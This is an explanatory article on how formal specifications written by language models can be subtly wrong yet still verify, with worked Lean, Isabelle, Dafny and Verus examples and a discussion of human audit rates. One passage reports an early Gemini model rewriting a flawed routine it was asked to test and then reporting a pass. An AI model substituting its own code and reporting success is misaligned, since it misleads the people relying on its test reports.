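# Whether humans catch errors in formal specifications written by language models

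## What is a misformalization, and why can a proof checker not catch it?

Formal verification means writing a mathematical claim, or a requirement on a program, in a language with exact rules and having a computer check a proof of it. A claim written this way is a formal statement, and one that defines what a program or system must do is a specification. Most formal statements begin as ordinary language, such as a textbook exercise, a bug report, or a line in a design document, which someone has to translate. Language models now do much of this translation, which researchers call autoformalization. A translation is faithful if it means the same thing as its source and a misformalization if it doesn't. The computer will check a proof of a misformalization just as it would check a proof of the right statement.

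### From a sentence to a checked proof

Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, programs in which a user states a theorem and builds a proof of it with a lot of help from automation. Neither system depends on that automation being correct. In Lean, each high-level proof command produces a proof term, a full record of the argument in the system's underlying logic, and a small program called the kernel, which does nothing else, checks that term. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) describes how Isabelle avoids this dependence in a different way. The programming language underneath Isabelle has a type for theorems, and only the kernel can construct objects of that type, so all other code must go through the kernel to create a theorem.

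Dafny and Verus do the same kind of job for programs. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust code. The programmer gives each function a precondition (keyword `requires`), which is what the function may assume about its input, and a postcondition (keyword `ensures`), which is what it must guarantee about its output. Together they form the function's contract. The verifier translates the claim that the code meets its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If verification succeeds, the result holds for every possible input, which testing cannot establish.

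The guide to Verus starts with a function that multiplies an 8-bit number by eight. Verus rejects it until the author adds a precondition that keeps the input between −16 and 15, because the result overflows for any other input. Verus also rejects code that calls the function with 10 and asserts that the answer is 80. The assertion is true, but Verus can't prove it until the function has a postcondition stating that the result is eight times the input. When Verus checks calling code, it uses only the function's contract (its precondition and postcondition) and ignores the function's body, so proofs about that calling code can't rely on anything the contract leaves out.

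Now take an informal sentence: "return the largest element of a list". A language model might translate it into Dafny like this.

```
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall x :: x in s ==> x <= m
```

Under this specification, the method takes a list with at least one element and returns a number that is in the list and that no element exceeds. The model then writes the body of the method, and the verifier checks it against these three conditions. In Lean, the counterpart would be a theorem that, for every non-empty list, the value of a function `largest` belongs to the list and no member exceeds it. The kernel then checks a proof of the theorem.

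Meaning can get lost in the first step, from the English sentence to the three conditions. Neither the verifier nor the kernel could detect this even in principle, because both compare one formal object with another and the English is not an input to either. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to score language models, draws a "trust boundary" at the kernel. The kernel guarantees that a given proof establishes a given formal statement. Everything before and after that check needs some other kind of validation.

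(The English can be at fault as well. The sentence above gives no hint about what to do with an empty list. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, has a nastier case: "remove duplicates" can mean keeping one copy of each repeated number, or dropping every number that repeats. No translation can be faithful to both.)

The people who build these systems already know this. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separated two questions: whether the supposed proof is a derivation in the formal system, and whether it proves the theorem that was claimed. A machine can answer the first, but Pollack wrote that the second is an informal question. The Lean Language Reference makes the same distinction. Its section *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four increasingly strict checks, from tick marks in the editor to a tool named comparator, which rebuilds the proof in a sandbox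 and can run it through several independently written kernels. Each check rules out some bugs or some ways of cheating that the previous one missed, but all four assume that the formal statement has its intended meaning.

### Four kinds of wrong statement

Small slips in the three conditions above are enough to produce every kind of misformalization.

Without `m in s`, the contract is too weak because it guarantees less than the sentence meant. It only requires the result to be at least as large as every element, so for the list 3, 7, 2 a program may return 8 or a million. *Getting Started with Dafny*, by Koenig and Leino, teaches this with a similar example. Its first contract for an absolute-value function requires only that the result not be negative, so a body that returns 0 for every input satisfies it.

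If the contract instead omits `|s| > 0`, it is too strong, because it requires the program to return an element of the list even when the list is empty, which no program can do. This kind of error tends to get noticed because the verifier rejects every attempt, though a programmer may spend a long time looking for a bug in the code before suspecting the contract. But if a contract is too strong and some program can still satisfy it, the verifier will accept that program without revealing the error.

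Adding a precondition, unlike adding a postcondition, weakens a contract, because it excuses the program from handling some inputs. Adding a hypothesis weakens a theorem in the same way, so omitting one makes the theorem stronger, and it may well be false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues nevertheless group missing hypotheses with the omissions that leave a statement weaker than intended, a description that fits a missing conclusion but not a missing hypothesis.

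The third kind is the vacuous statement, which is true only because its assumptions can never all hold at once. Suppose the model adds the precondition `s[i] != s[j]` for all positions `i` and `j`, to require that the elements all be different, but doesn't exclude the case where `i` and `j` are the same position. Every element then has to differ from itself, so no non-empty list qualifies, the contract applies to no input at all, and every program meets it. Logically this is the extreme case of "too weak", but it looks different on the page because the postcondition can be perfect while the contract is worthless. An exercise in the Dafny guide leads students to this kind of contract. It keeps a complete contract for absolute value, changes the body to `y := x + 1`, and asks for a precondition that makes the method verify. For `x` of zero or more, the contract requires `x + 1 = x`. For negative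 `x` it requires `x + 1 = −x`, which gives `x = −1/2`. No integer satisfies either equation, so the method verifies only with a precondition that no input can meet.

Finally, a statement can be about the wrong thing. If `x <= m` is reversed to `m <= x`, the contract describes the smallest element instead of the largest. This contract is neither weaker nor stronger than the right one, and a program can satisfy it without exploiting a loophole. The program being checked can also be replaced with a different one. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a 2026 post by formal-methods engineers, describes how an early Gemini model, asked to write tests for a deliberately flawed sorting routine, rewrote the routine correctly, tested its own version and reported a pass. That was testing, not proof, but a model could make the same substitution when it re-creates a program in Lean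 and then proves things about the re-creation.

### Why the last check falls to a person

A second formal statement could check the first only if somebody had already compared the second with the English, which is the same problem again. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a study of whether language models can fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs, lists a specification's strength and its agreement with the original request among the properties that are hard to check mechanically, because they relate a formal object to an informal one.

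Tests can catch some misformalizations that a proof checker cannot. Lahiri describes a method that runs a specification against examples of inputs with their correct outputs. A specification is too strong if it rejects a correct output, and too weak if it accepts a corrupted version of one. Expert reviewers had labelled one Dafny contract for "the common elements of two lists" as strong, but testing it this way revealed that an empty result always satisfies it, because the contract required everything in the result to be common to both lists but did not require everything common to be in the result. The examples still have to come from someone's idea of the right answer. Lahiri concludes that a specification has no oracle other than the user, and Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, accordingly leaves the human to check the question while the verifier checks the answer.

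In a human audit, a person checks whether a formal statement matches what people intended. The Lean community's guideline *Did you prove it?* says that if someone claims a theorem not already stated in Mathlib, the human-reviewed mathematics library for Lean, a Lean expert must be able to confirm that the statement matches the claim. The guideline notes that anybody can write a complicated definition and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`.

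The audit is much less work than reading the proof, but it can take more work than it appears to. According to the Kepler conjecture, no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The main part of its formal proof, which a team completed in 2014, runs to about 450,000 lines and 1.3 billion elementary inference steps, none of which anyone has to read. The final theorem of that part fits on two lines, and its conclusion is a single name, `the_kepler_conjecture`. To know what the theorem means, an auditor has to read the definition of that name and every definition it depends on. Adams notes that a mistake in any one of them would mean that the project had proved something other than what it claimed.

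Some proposals for AI safety depend heavily on this step. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This approach is attractive because people don't need to understand the AI system or the proof. If the proof is formal, they only need to trust a checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

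These designs do need the specification and the world model to be right, and some have machines write both. The paper's ladder of approaches to specifications includes specifications that an AI system synthesises from parts, with humans auditing every part. Its ladder for world models includes causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human domain experts have fully audited. Dalrymple and colleagues also count it as a benefit that regulators and other outsiders can audit the specification. All of this relies on the same human audit as before, but the auditor now reads a definition of "harm" instead of "largest element". Missed errors would also be more serious. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy which tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a system optimises against it.

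The paper does predict that AI will help, for instance by criticising draft specifications or by generating cases on which two drafts differ. It also sketches a training loop that treats a machine-translated statement as a correct transcription once a prover has proved it and it helps prove other results, as its informal counterpart does. Proof alone would be a poor filter, since vacuous and too-weak statements are often the easiest to prove. The loop therefore has to rely on the usefulness test to catch them, and that test would probably expose a vacuous statement much sooner than a slightly weak one.

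### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

How much protection the audit gives depends on how often the auditor notices. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 machine-written statements, of which 10 are wrong, with this result:

| | Reviewer marks it wrong | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement is wrong** | 2 | 8 |
| **Statement is faithful** | 3 | 87 |

The detection rate is the share of wrong statements that the reviewer marks as wrong, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful statements that the reviewer marks as wrong, here 3 out of 90, or about 3%. Describing a reviewer's performance requires both rates, because a reviewer who marked everything as wrong would have a perfect detection rate but would not help anyone tell wrong statements from faithful ones.

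A single figure, percent agreement, often stands in for the pair. It is the share of all verdicts that match the truth, and for this reviewer it is 89%, which sounds respectable. A reviewer who accepted all 100 statements without reading them would score 90%. The arithmetic behind this is simple. If *p* is the share of statements that are wrong, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

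agreement = *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *F*).

When errors are rare, *p* is small and the detection rate has little effect on the total. Users of the statements care about how many of the accepted ones are wrong. Here, 8 of the 95 accepted statements are wrong, or 8.4%, compared with 10% before review.

Agreement between two reviewers has the same weakness. If each marks 5% of statements as wrong at random, they will still agree on about 90% of them.

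A detection rate is harder to measure than an agreement figure because someone has to know which statements are wrong. Researchers can plant errors or rely on a later, more careful review to find them. With the second method, errors that everyone missed aren't counted, so the measured detection rate is too high.

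## What do wrong Lean and Isabelle statements look like?

Most of the wrong statements that people have found in Lean and Isabelle come from a few kinds of mistake. Both systems accept these statements because a statement only has to be well formed. Many differ from a faithful version by only a symbol or two. The same mistake can have quite different consequences depending on where it occurs.

### Zero, subtraction and division

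In a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. With the names changed, it reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive cube is a sum of two positive cubes, and likewise for higher powers. But ℕ includes 0 in Lean, so `x = y = z = 0` with `k = 3` is a counterexample. So is 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so ruling out only the all-zero case wouldn't fix the statement. The code still compiles because it defines a statement without attempting a proof. Buzzard thinks any mathematician who is competent in Lean would spot the mistake. A mathematician who doesn't know Lean well might well miss it, since many textbooks use ℕ for the natural numbers starting at 1.

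Nobody can prove Buzzard's version, so the error would surface eventually. When the forgotten zero sits in a hypothesis, the opposite happens. FormalMath, one of the collections that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited, contains this theorem:

```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

The hypothesis in the source problem is that, for every positive `n`, the sum of `a d` over the divisors `d` of `n` is 2ⁿ. The Lean version also includes `n = 0`. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of zero as empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. No sequence satisfies the hypothesis, so the theorem is vacuously true and can be proved without number theory.

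Definitions can also be wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper behind a collection of 7,559 Lean statements centred on open research problems, includes a faulty definition of groups with polynomial growth. In such a group, the number of elements reachable in at most `n` steps from a finite set of generators stays below C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The Lean version required this for every `n`, including `n = 0`, where the count is 1 (the identity element) but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. This forced d to be 0, which made the bound constant, so only finite groups satisfied the definition.

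Subtraction in ℕ stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Another FormalMath problem compares two sets, the numbers a² + 1 and the numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive integers a and b. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, the b-set contains the whole a-set and also the number 1. The Lean statement copies the formulas exactly:

```
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
  {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
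```

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's ℕ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

The a-set is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In Lean the b-set is missing both 1 and 2, so the inclusion is reversed and the statement is false. A reader who compares the formulas symbol by symbol will find no difference.

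Division has two traps. Dividing by zero returns zero instead of failing, which matters in this exercise from ProofNet, a collection of textbook problems:

```
theorem exercise_6_3 {n : ℕ} (a b : Fin n → ℝ) :
    (∑ i, a i * b i)^2 ≤
      (∑ i : Fin n, i * a i^2) * (∑ i, b i^2 / i)
```

The textbook's index runs from 1 to n, but Lean's `Fin n` runs from 0 to n − 1, so the first term has weight 0 in one sum and divisor 0 in the other. Lean evaluates division by zero as 0, so for `n = 1` the right-hand side is 0 × 0, and the inequality fails whenever both numbers are nonzero. A reader would notice a division by zero on paper, but the zero isn't visible in the Lean statement.

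The other trap is that division of whole numbers rounds down. A problem asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9, and the answer is 5. The Lean version, `IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5`, doesn't specify a number type, so Lean defaults to ℕ. Then 1/2 becomes 0 and n/9 stays at 0 until n reaches 9, so the least such n is 9. *Formal Conjectures* notes that, for the same reason, `1 / 2 * 2` equals 0 or 1 depending on the type that Lean infers.

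(Auditors can misremember these conventions too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the logarithm of a negative number as zero. Mathlib actually returns the logarithm of its absolute value.)

### Missing and contradictory hypotheses

An olympiad problem gives 997 points in the plane, colours the midpoint of every pair red, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version read:

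```
theorem apmo_1991_p2 (points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ) :
    (red_points points).card ≥ 1991
```

The Lean statement represents the 997 points as a function, `points`, from 997 labels to the plane, but it omits the condition, implied by the English "997 points", that the points are all different. If the function sends every label to the same place, there is only one red point and the theorem is false.

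Omitting a condition on an object that the theorem claims to exist has the reverse effect and makes the theorem too weak. Another exercise asks for a proof that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p.) The Lean conclusion was `∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal`, which doesn't require `p` to be prime, so it can be proved by taking `p = 1` and the subgroup with one element. The omission is easy to miss because "Sylow" implies a prime to anyone who has taken a course in group theory.

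Some missing hypotheses do no harm. Ammanamanchi and colleagues lead their discussion of this pattern with a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The exercise is to find a subspace that meets the null space of T only in zero and that T maps onto the whole range of T. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which makes it a true generalisation of the exercise. With the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses, every subspace of a vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space has the required properties. The audit mistakenly claims that the result can fail without the hypothesis. A reader who notices the omission by comparing the two texts still needs linear algebra to judge whether it matters.

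Contradictory hypotheses are harder to see because each can look right by itself. This pair comes from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, and should mean that N is the smallest period of an infinite repeating word W:

```
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

Shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word. Another hypothesis makes N at least 3, so `hW'` also requires that 0 not be a period. These assumptions contradict each other, and a model "solved" the problem in a few lines by deriving the contradiction. In English, "smallest period" means the smallest positive one, and people rarely write "positive".

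A second example comes from an inequality about an increasing list a₁ < … < aₙ. The source sets aₙ₊₁ = a₁ so that the indices wrap around. The Lean version gives the list n + 1 entries and requires the whole list to be increasing, but also requires the last entry to equal the first.

Contradictory assumptions can also be exactly right. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, count the following Isabelle output as a perfect translation of an olympiad problem, which asks for a proof that no function f on the non-negative integers satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987:

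```
theorem
  fixes f :: "nat ⇒ nat"
  assumes "∀n. f (f n) = n + 1987"
  shows False
```

This is a normal way to state that something doesn't exist. A check that looked only for impossible assumptions would flag both this and the CombiBench theorem, and only the source problem shows which one is a mistake.

### One theorem, three translations

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, translate one sentence into Lean three times: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. Version A is faithful:

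```
theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The statement assumes that K is compact and non-empty and that f is continuous on K. It concludes that f attains a maximum on K, meaning that there is a point x in K with f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in K.

Version B is the same but without the `hne` line, so the set can be empty. The empty set is closed and bounded, so it is compact, and every function is continuous on it. B would therefore imply that the empty set contains a point x, so B is false.

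Version C keeps all the hypotheses of A and swaps the quantifiers in the conclusion:

```
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Now x may depend on y, so x can be y itself, and the inequality becomes f(y) ≤ f(y), which always holds. For example, f(x) = x has no maximum on the open interval (0, 1), because for any point in the interval there is a larger one. The conclusion of A therefore fails for this function, but the conclusion of C still holds.

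Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. A prover would get stuck on B, which might prompt someone to recheck the statement. It would prove both A and C, so Mohammad and Sheikh argue that success doesn't help tell them apart. That is true if the reader sees only pass or fail, but the proof of C is one line, `fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl _⟩`, and uses none of the three hypotheses. A theorem about continuous functions on compact sets is worth rechecking if its proof needs neither continuity nor compactness.

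B's error could be blamed on the English sentence, which never says that the set is non-empty. B is therefore the most literal translation of the three. A reviewer who checks each English phrase against the Lean code would pass B and might wonder where `hne` in A came from.

Quantifier errors can also come from declarations outside the theorem. Erdős problem 944 asks whether graphs with certain properties exist for every number of colours k ≥ 4 and every r ≥ 1. The Lean version ended in `∃ (G : SimpleGraph V), G.IsErdos944 k r`, but the set of vertices `V` was declared elsewhere in the file. This fixes the vertices before k is chosen, so the theorem is true only if, say, some graph on three vertices needs a thousand colours. The repair moves `V` inside the "there exists".

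### Missing parts, misplaced brackets and misleading names

Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and then asks when equality occurs. Several versions of miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, conclude with this alone:

```
0 ≤ a^2 * b * (a - b) + b^2 * c * (b - c)
      + c^2 * a * (c - a)
```

Everything here is correct, and every symbol has a counterpart in the source, but a second clause is missing. A reader who checks each part of the Lean code against the English will find nothing wrong. A later version adds that the expression is zero exactly when `a = b ∧ b = c`.

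A bracket can do as much damage as a missing clause. One Erdős problem asks whether f(n)/n has an infinite upper limit, that is, whether it keeps reaching arbitrarily large values. Simplified, the wrong and right versions are:

```
limsup (fun n ↦ f n / n = ⊤)     -- wrong
limsup (fun n ↦ f n / n) = ⊤     -- right
```

The wrong version takes the upper limit of a sequence of truth values, which Lean allows. It is therefore true only if f(n)/n equals infinity for infinitely many n, which is impossible because a ratio of two whole numbers is always finite.

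Some errors are subtler because a library definition may not mean what its name suggests. Erdős problem 274 is whether a group can be divided into two or more cosets (shifted copies of subgroups), all of different sizes, so that each element lies in exactly one. The original Lean version used `Partition (⊤ : Subgroup G)`. In Mathlib, the parts of a `Partition` must cover the whole set when they are ordinary sets, but when they are subgroups they only have to generate the whole group. For example, the horizontal and vertical axes generate the plane, though most points lie on neither. To notice the error, a reader must know how the general definition applies to subgroups.

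Custom definitions can mislead in the same way. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of `HasOddCoeffs`, which was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required `∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)`. Lean assigns every polynomial a coefficient for each power of the variable, and the coefficients above the degree are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfies the definition.

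### The record in Isabelle

As in Lean, Isabelle's natural numbers start at 0, subtraction on them stops at 0, and division by zero returns 0, so the same arithmetic mistakes are possible. The published record of wrong statements starts earlier for Isabelle than for Lean. Wu and colleagues read 150 translations of school competition problems by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and judged 38 of them perfect. In 46 cases Codex failed to match an informal concept to its Isabelle counterpart, in 35 it misapplied a function, and in 26 an assumption was missing or inconsistent. One translation could have several faults. Many of the faults were crude, such as writing `!n` for the factorial of n, where Isabelle uses `fact n`.

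In that study, Codex wrote `linear f` for a school problem about a "linear function", and Wu and colleagues describe the name as made up. Isabelle's libraries do have a predicate `linear`, but it has the meaning from linear algebra, which requires f(0) = 0 and so excludes school linear functions such as 3x + 1. This error would be harder to catch today because, with the right library loaded, Isabelle would accept the hypothesis, and the theorem would cover fewer functions than the problem does.

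Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs*, moved from competition problems to definitions, taking 56 from Wikipedia and 30 from machine-learning papers. Isabelle accepted about 11% of GPT-4o's first attempts on the Wikipedia test set and 13% on the definitions from papers, against 25% on miniF2F. These are rates of acceptance by Isabelle and don't measure faithfulness. Their own sample shows the gap. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that item i beats item j, where each item has a positive score. With shorter names, GPT-4o's definition reads:

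```
definition bt :: "real ⇒ real ⇒ real"
  where "bt s t = s / (s + t)"
```

Zhang and colleagues use this definition to illustrate a missing library import. With the import fixed, Isabelle would accept it, but it omits the original condition that the scores be positive, so scores of 2 and −1 give a "probability" of 2. Formalizers sometimes leave such conditions out of a definition on purpose and put them in each theorem that uses it. A reviewer who sees only the definition can't tell whether the theorems will include the condition.

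Everyday language brings its own confusions. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), a model's Isabelle attempt renders "A man and a woman are two people" like this:

```
"∀x. (Man x ∧ Woman x) ⟶ TwoPeople x"
```

The formula keeps the order of the English words but has only one variable, so it means that any individual who is both a man and a woman is two people. Isabelle rejected the attempt as a whole, though this line is well formed.

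In *Relative formalization in Isabelle/HOL of a result in inverse problems*, Cârstea (2026) had OpenAI models translate and prove one of Cârstea's own theorems, taking several results from the literature as assumptions. The original text used the term "Lipschitz domain" without specifying which meaning applied, and the models chose a different meaning from the one a cited result relied on. The published Isabelle files define two. Under the narrower definition, the boundary looks locally like the graph of a function with bounded slope. Under the wider one, some map with bounded distortion flattens the boundary locally. A theorem that holds for the narrower class may fail for the wider one, and a formal proof that assumed it there would then rest on a false statement. Cârstea thinks errors in cited results are more dangerous than errors in the main theorem, because a small slip in the main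 theorem may only misstate it slightly, whereas published results are often close to the best possible, so a slightly stronger version may be false. The statements, definitions and cited results came to about 1,400 lines, which Cârstea considered too many for a person to check in a reasonable time.

### Two ways to sort the errors

*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations by where the fault lies. At the translation level the informal text was accurate and explicit, and the formalizer got it wrong. At the underspecified level the text was accurate but left something out. At the source level the text itself was not what its author intended. Maintainers had fixed 291 misformalizations when the paper appeared:

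| Level | Type | What went wrong | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parsed the text differently, as with a misplaced bracket | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | A type or operator behaved unexpectedly, as with zero in ℕ | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | Wrong quantifier or connective, or a stated hypothesis left out | 140 (48%) |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The source relied on something that experts take for granted | 23 (8%) |
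| Source | Reporting | The claim changed as people repeated it | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The original contained an error | 1 (0.3%) |

About 87% of the fixes corrected errors in the translation. That figure covers only the errors people found, and comparing a statement with its source is much better at exposing a bad translation than a bad source. The figure also mixes human and machine work, because contributors wrote the early statements by hand and most of the recent ones with AI tools.

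A problem in ProverBench, another collection, shows why source errors are easy to miss. It gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Substituting for y turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the formula has x and u swapped, and its left side should be u + x√3. The Lean version leaves out the definition of u and copies the swapped formula, so a reviewer who only compared the two formulas would approve them.

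Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort faults by the repair they need. Their "fidelity" category covers the translation and has four parts: specification errors, where content is missing; formalization errors, where content is present but wrong; mismatched types and definitions; and hazards of Lean's arithmetic. Two other categories cover problems outside the statement's meaning: loopholes in how a benchmark accepts proofs, and decay as Lean and its libraries change. The distinction between specification and formalization errors is not always clear. The audit classifies the 1983 olympiad problem under formalization, but its detailed definitions count omitting the second half of "prove P and determine when equality holds" as a specification error. Any comparison of how well reviewers or tools do on the two kinds is therefore ambiguous too.

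### What a tool can find

Programs are best at catching errors in arithmetic. For each `a - b` in ℕ, the Lean checkers built by Ammanamanchi and colleagues try to prove `b ≤ a` from the theorem's hypotheses and issue a warning if they fail. For `a / b`, they try to prove that `b` isn't zero. These checks would catch the reversed inclusion and the textbook inequality above. The checkers prove only about 60% of the conditions that do hold, so many warnings are false alarms. Of 4,833 findings, only 398 came with a proof that the statement was faulty.

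Other checkers search for counterexamples among small values, which would immediately refute Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. Isabelle has had similar tools for years. Nitpick looks for a small finite model in which a statement fails, and Quickcheck tries random values. Lean's richer types make such searches harder. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* also run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's automated prover, on the collection and inspect any open conjecture that it proves or disproves, which usually turns out to be misformalized.

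All of these methods look for statements that are false, vacuous or suspiciously easy, so they don't detect a statement that is true, reasonably hard and different from its source. Mohammad and Sheikh planted errors in Lean statements by mechanical rules and measured how many each method flagged. Treating a failed proof attempt as a warning caught 62% of dropped hypotheses, 46% of swapped quantifiers and only 18% of type errors. Their own tool, which generates consequences that the English sentence should or shouldn't have and tests whether the same holds for the Lean statement, caught 93%, 94% and 66%, respectively. These percentages are best treated as approximate, because the class sizes listed in the paper add up to 2,132 statements, not the reported 2,183.

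In one of their case studies, the tool accepted a Lean candidate that replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. The original sentence was "Every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective". A separate check on types flagged the mismatch, which Mohammad and Sheikh attributed to a difference of convention, on the grounds that the statement makes no use of inverses. But the theorem is false for monoids. One counterexample maps the whole numbers from 0 upwards, under addition, to {0, 1}, where the operation is "take the larger". It sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. Only 0 goes to 0, so the kernel is trivial, but 1 and 2 both go to 1. Readers need some algebra to see that the change of type turned a true theorem into a false one.

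A Lean statement can differ from the original even when both may well be true. OpenAI published a Lean formalization alongside its proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared a lemma in OpenAI's paper with its closest Lean counterpart. OpenAI's paper bounds m derivatives of a function's output using m + 4 derivatives of its input. The Lean lemma needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. The difference comes from an infinite sum in the proof. The paper's terms shrink like the third power of the frequency, which is just enough for the sum to converge in two dimensions, while the Lean proof uses a fourth power, which requires an extra derivative. The mismatch doesn't affect the final theorem that Lean checked, but the Lean code doesn't confirm the lemma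 as printed. Finding the mismatch meant tracing a "+ 5" through two hypotheses and knowing which norm they correspond to. GPT-6 Astra also found it, in under four minutes, after Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma to look at.

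## What do wrong Dafny and Verus specifications look like, and how common are they?

In Dafny and Verus, a language model often writes both the program and its specification. If both are wrong in the same way, the verifier reports success because the program matches the specification. The individual mistakes resemble those in Lean and Isabelle, such as a missing conclusion, an extra assumption, or an off-by-one index.

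### Contracts that verify anyway

One requirement in Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, is to sort a list, and the contract requires only that the output be in increasing order. In Dafny it might look like this, shown with a body that exploits it:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts this program because the postcondition compares every pair of positions in the result, and an empty list has none. A correct sorting routine also verifies, so testing the contract with one does not reveal that it is too weak. The missing line is `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)`, which requires the result to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

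Another contract is for a method that should remove the front element of an array and return the rest. With the names changed, it reads:

```
method RemoveFront(items: array<int>) returns (rest: array<int>)
  requires items.Length > 0
  ensures rest[..] == items[0..items.Length - 1]
```

A Dafny slice includes its first index and excludes its second, so this one contains everything except the last element. The right slice is `items[1..]`. The contract verifies because the accompanying body also drops the last element. The verifier doesn't run tests, but almost any test would expose the mistake, since the two slices are equal only when all the elements are the same.

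The `RemoveFront` contract comes from CloverBench, a set of 62 hand-written textbook programs, each with an English description and a contract. Its makers also created damaged versions by changing the description, the contract, or both the contract and the body. Amster and colleagues use 182 of these versions, and Dafny verifies all of them, as the makers intended. Because people planted these errors, they don't show how often models make such mistakes, but they are useful for measuring detection rates.

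Models produce similar contracts without any help. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the contract of a method that returns an index where `x` occurs in an array, or −1 if it doesn't occur. One attempt was:

```
ensures index == -1 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] != x
ensures index >= 0 ==> 0 <= index < a.Length && a[index] == x
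```

A correct search satisfies both lines, but so does a method that always returns −2. Another attempt added `-1 <= index < a.Length`, which fixes the problem. A third also required that `x` not occur before `index`, which is too strong because the English description allows any occurrence. Dafny verified the same loop against all three contracts because the loop happens to return the first occurrence.

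Preconditions can exclude inputs that the program will meet in practice. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search method that should accept any sorted array, but whose precondition requires each element to be strictly greater than the one before. This excludes the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, so a verified program may do anything with it. Dafny and Verus check the precondition at every call from verified code, so the error will surface there, but calls from unverified code produce no warning.

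Such a precondition can look like diligence. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained small models to write Dafny specifications and present this output, shown here with different names, as a success:

```
method DivideHundred(d: int) returns (q: int)
  requires d != 0
  requires d != 0 && 100 % d == 0
  ensures q == 100 / d
```

They credit the model with making a hidden assumption explicit. But the body is `q := 100 / d`, which needs only `d != 0`. The second precondition limits the method to the 18 integers that divide 100 exactly, so the contract doesn't cover division by 3. That precondition is a mistake unless somebody wanted exact division.

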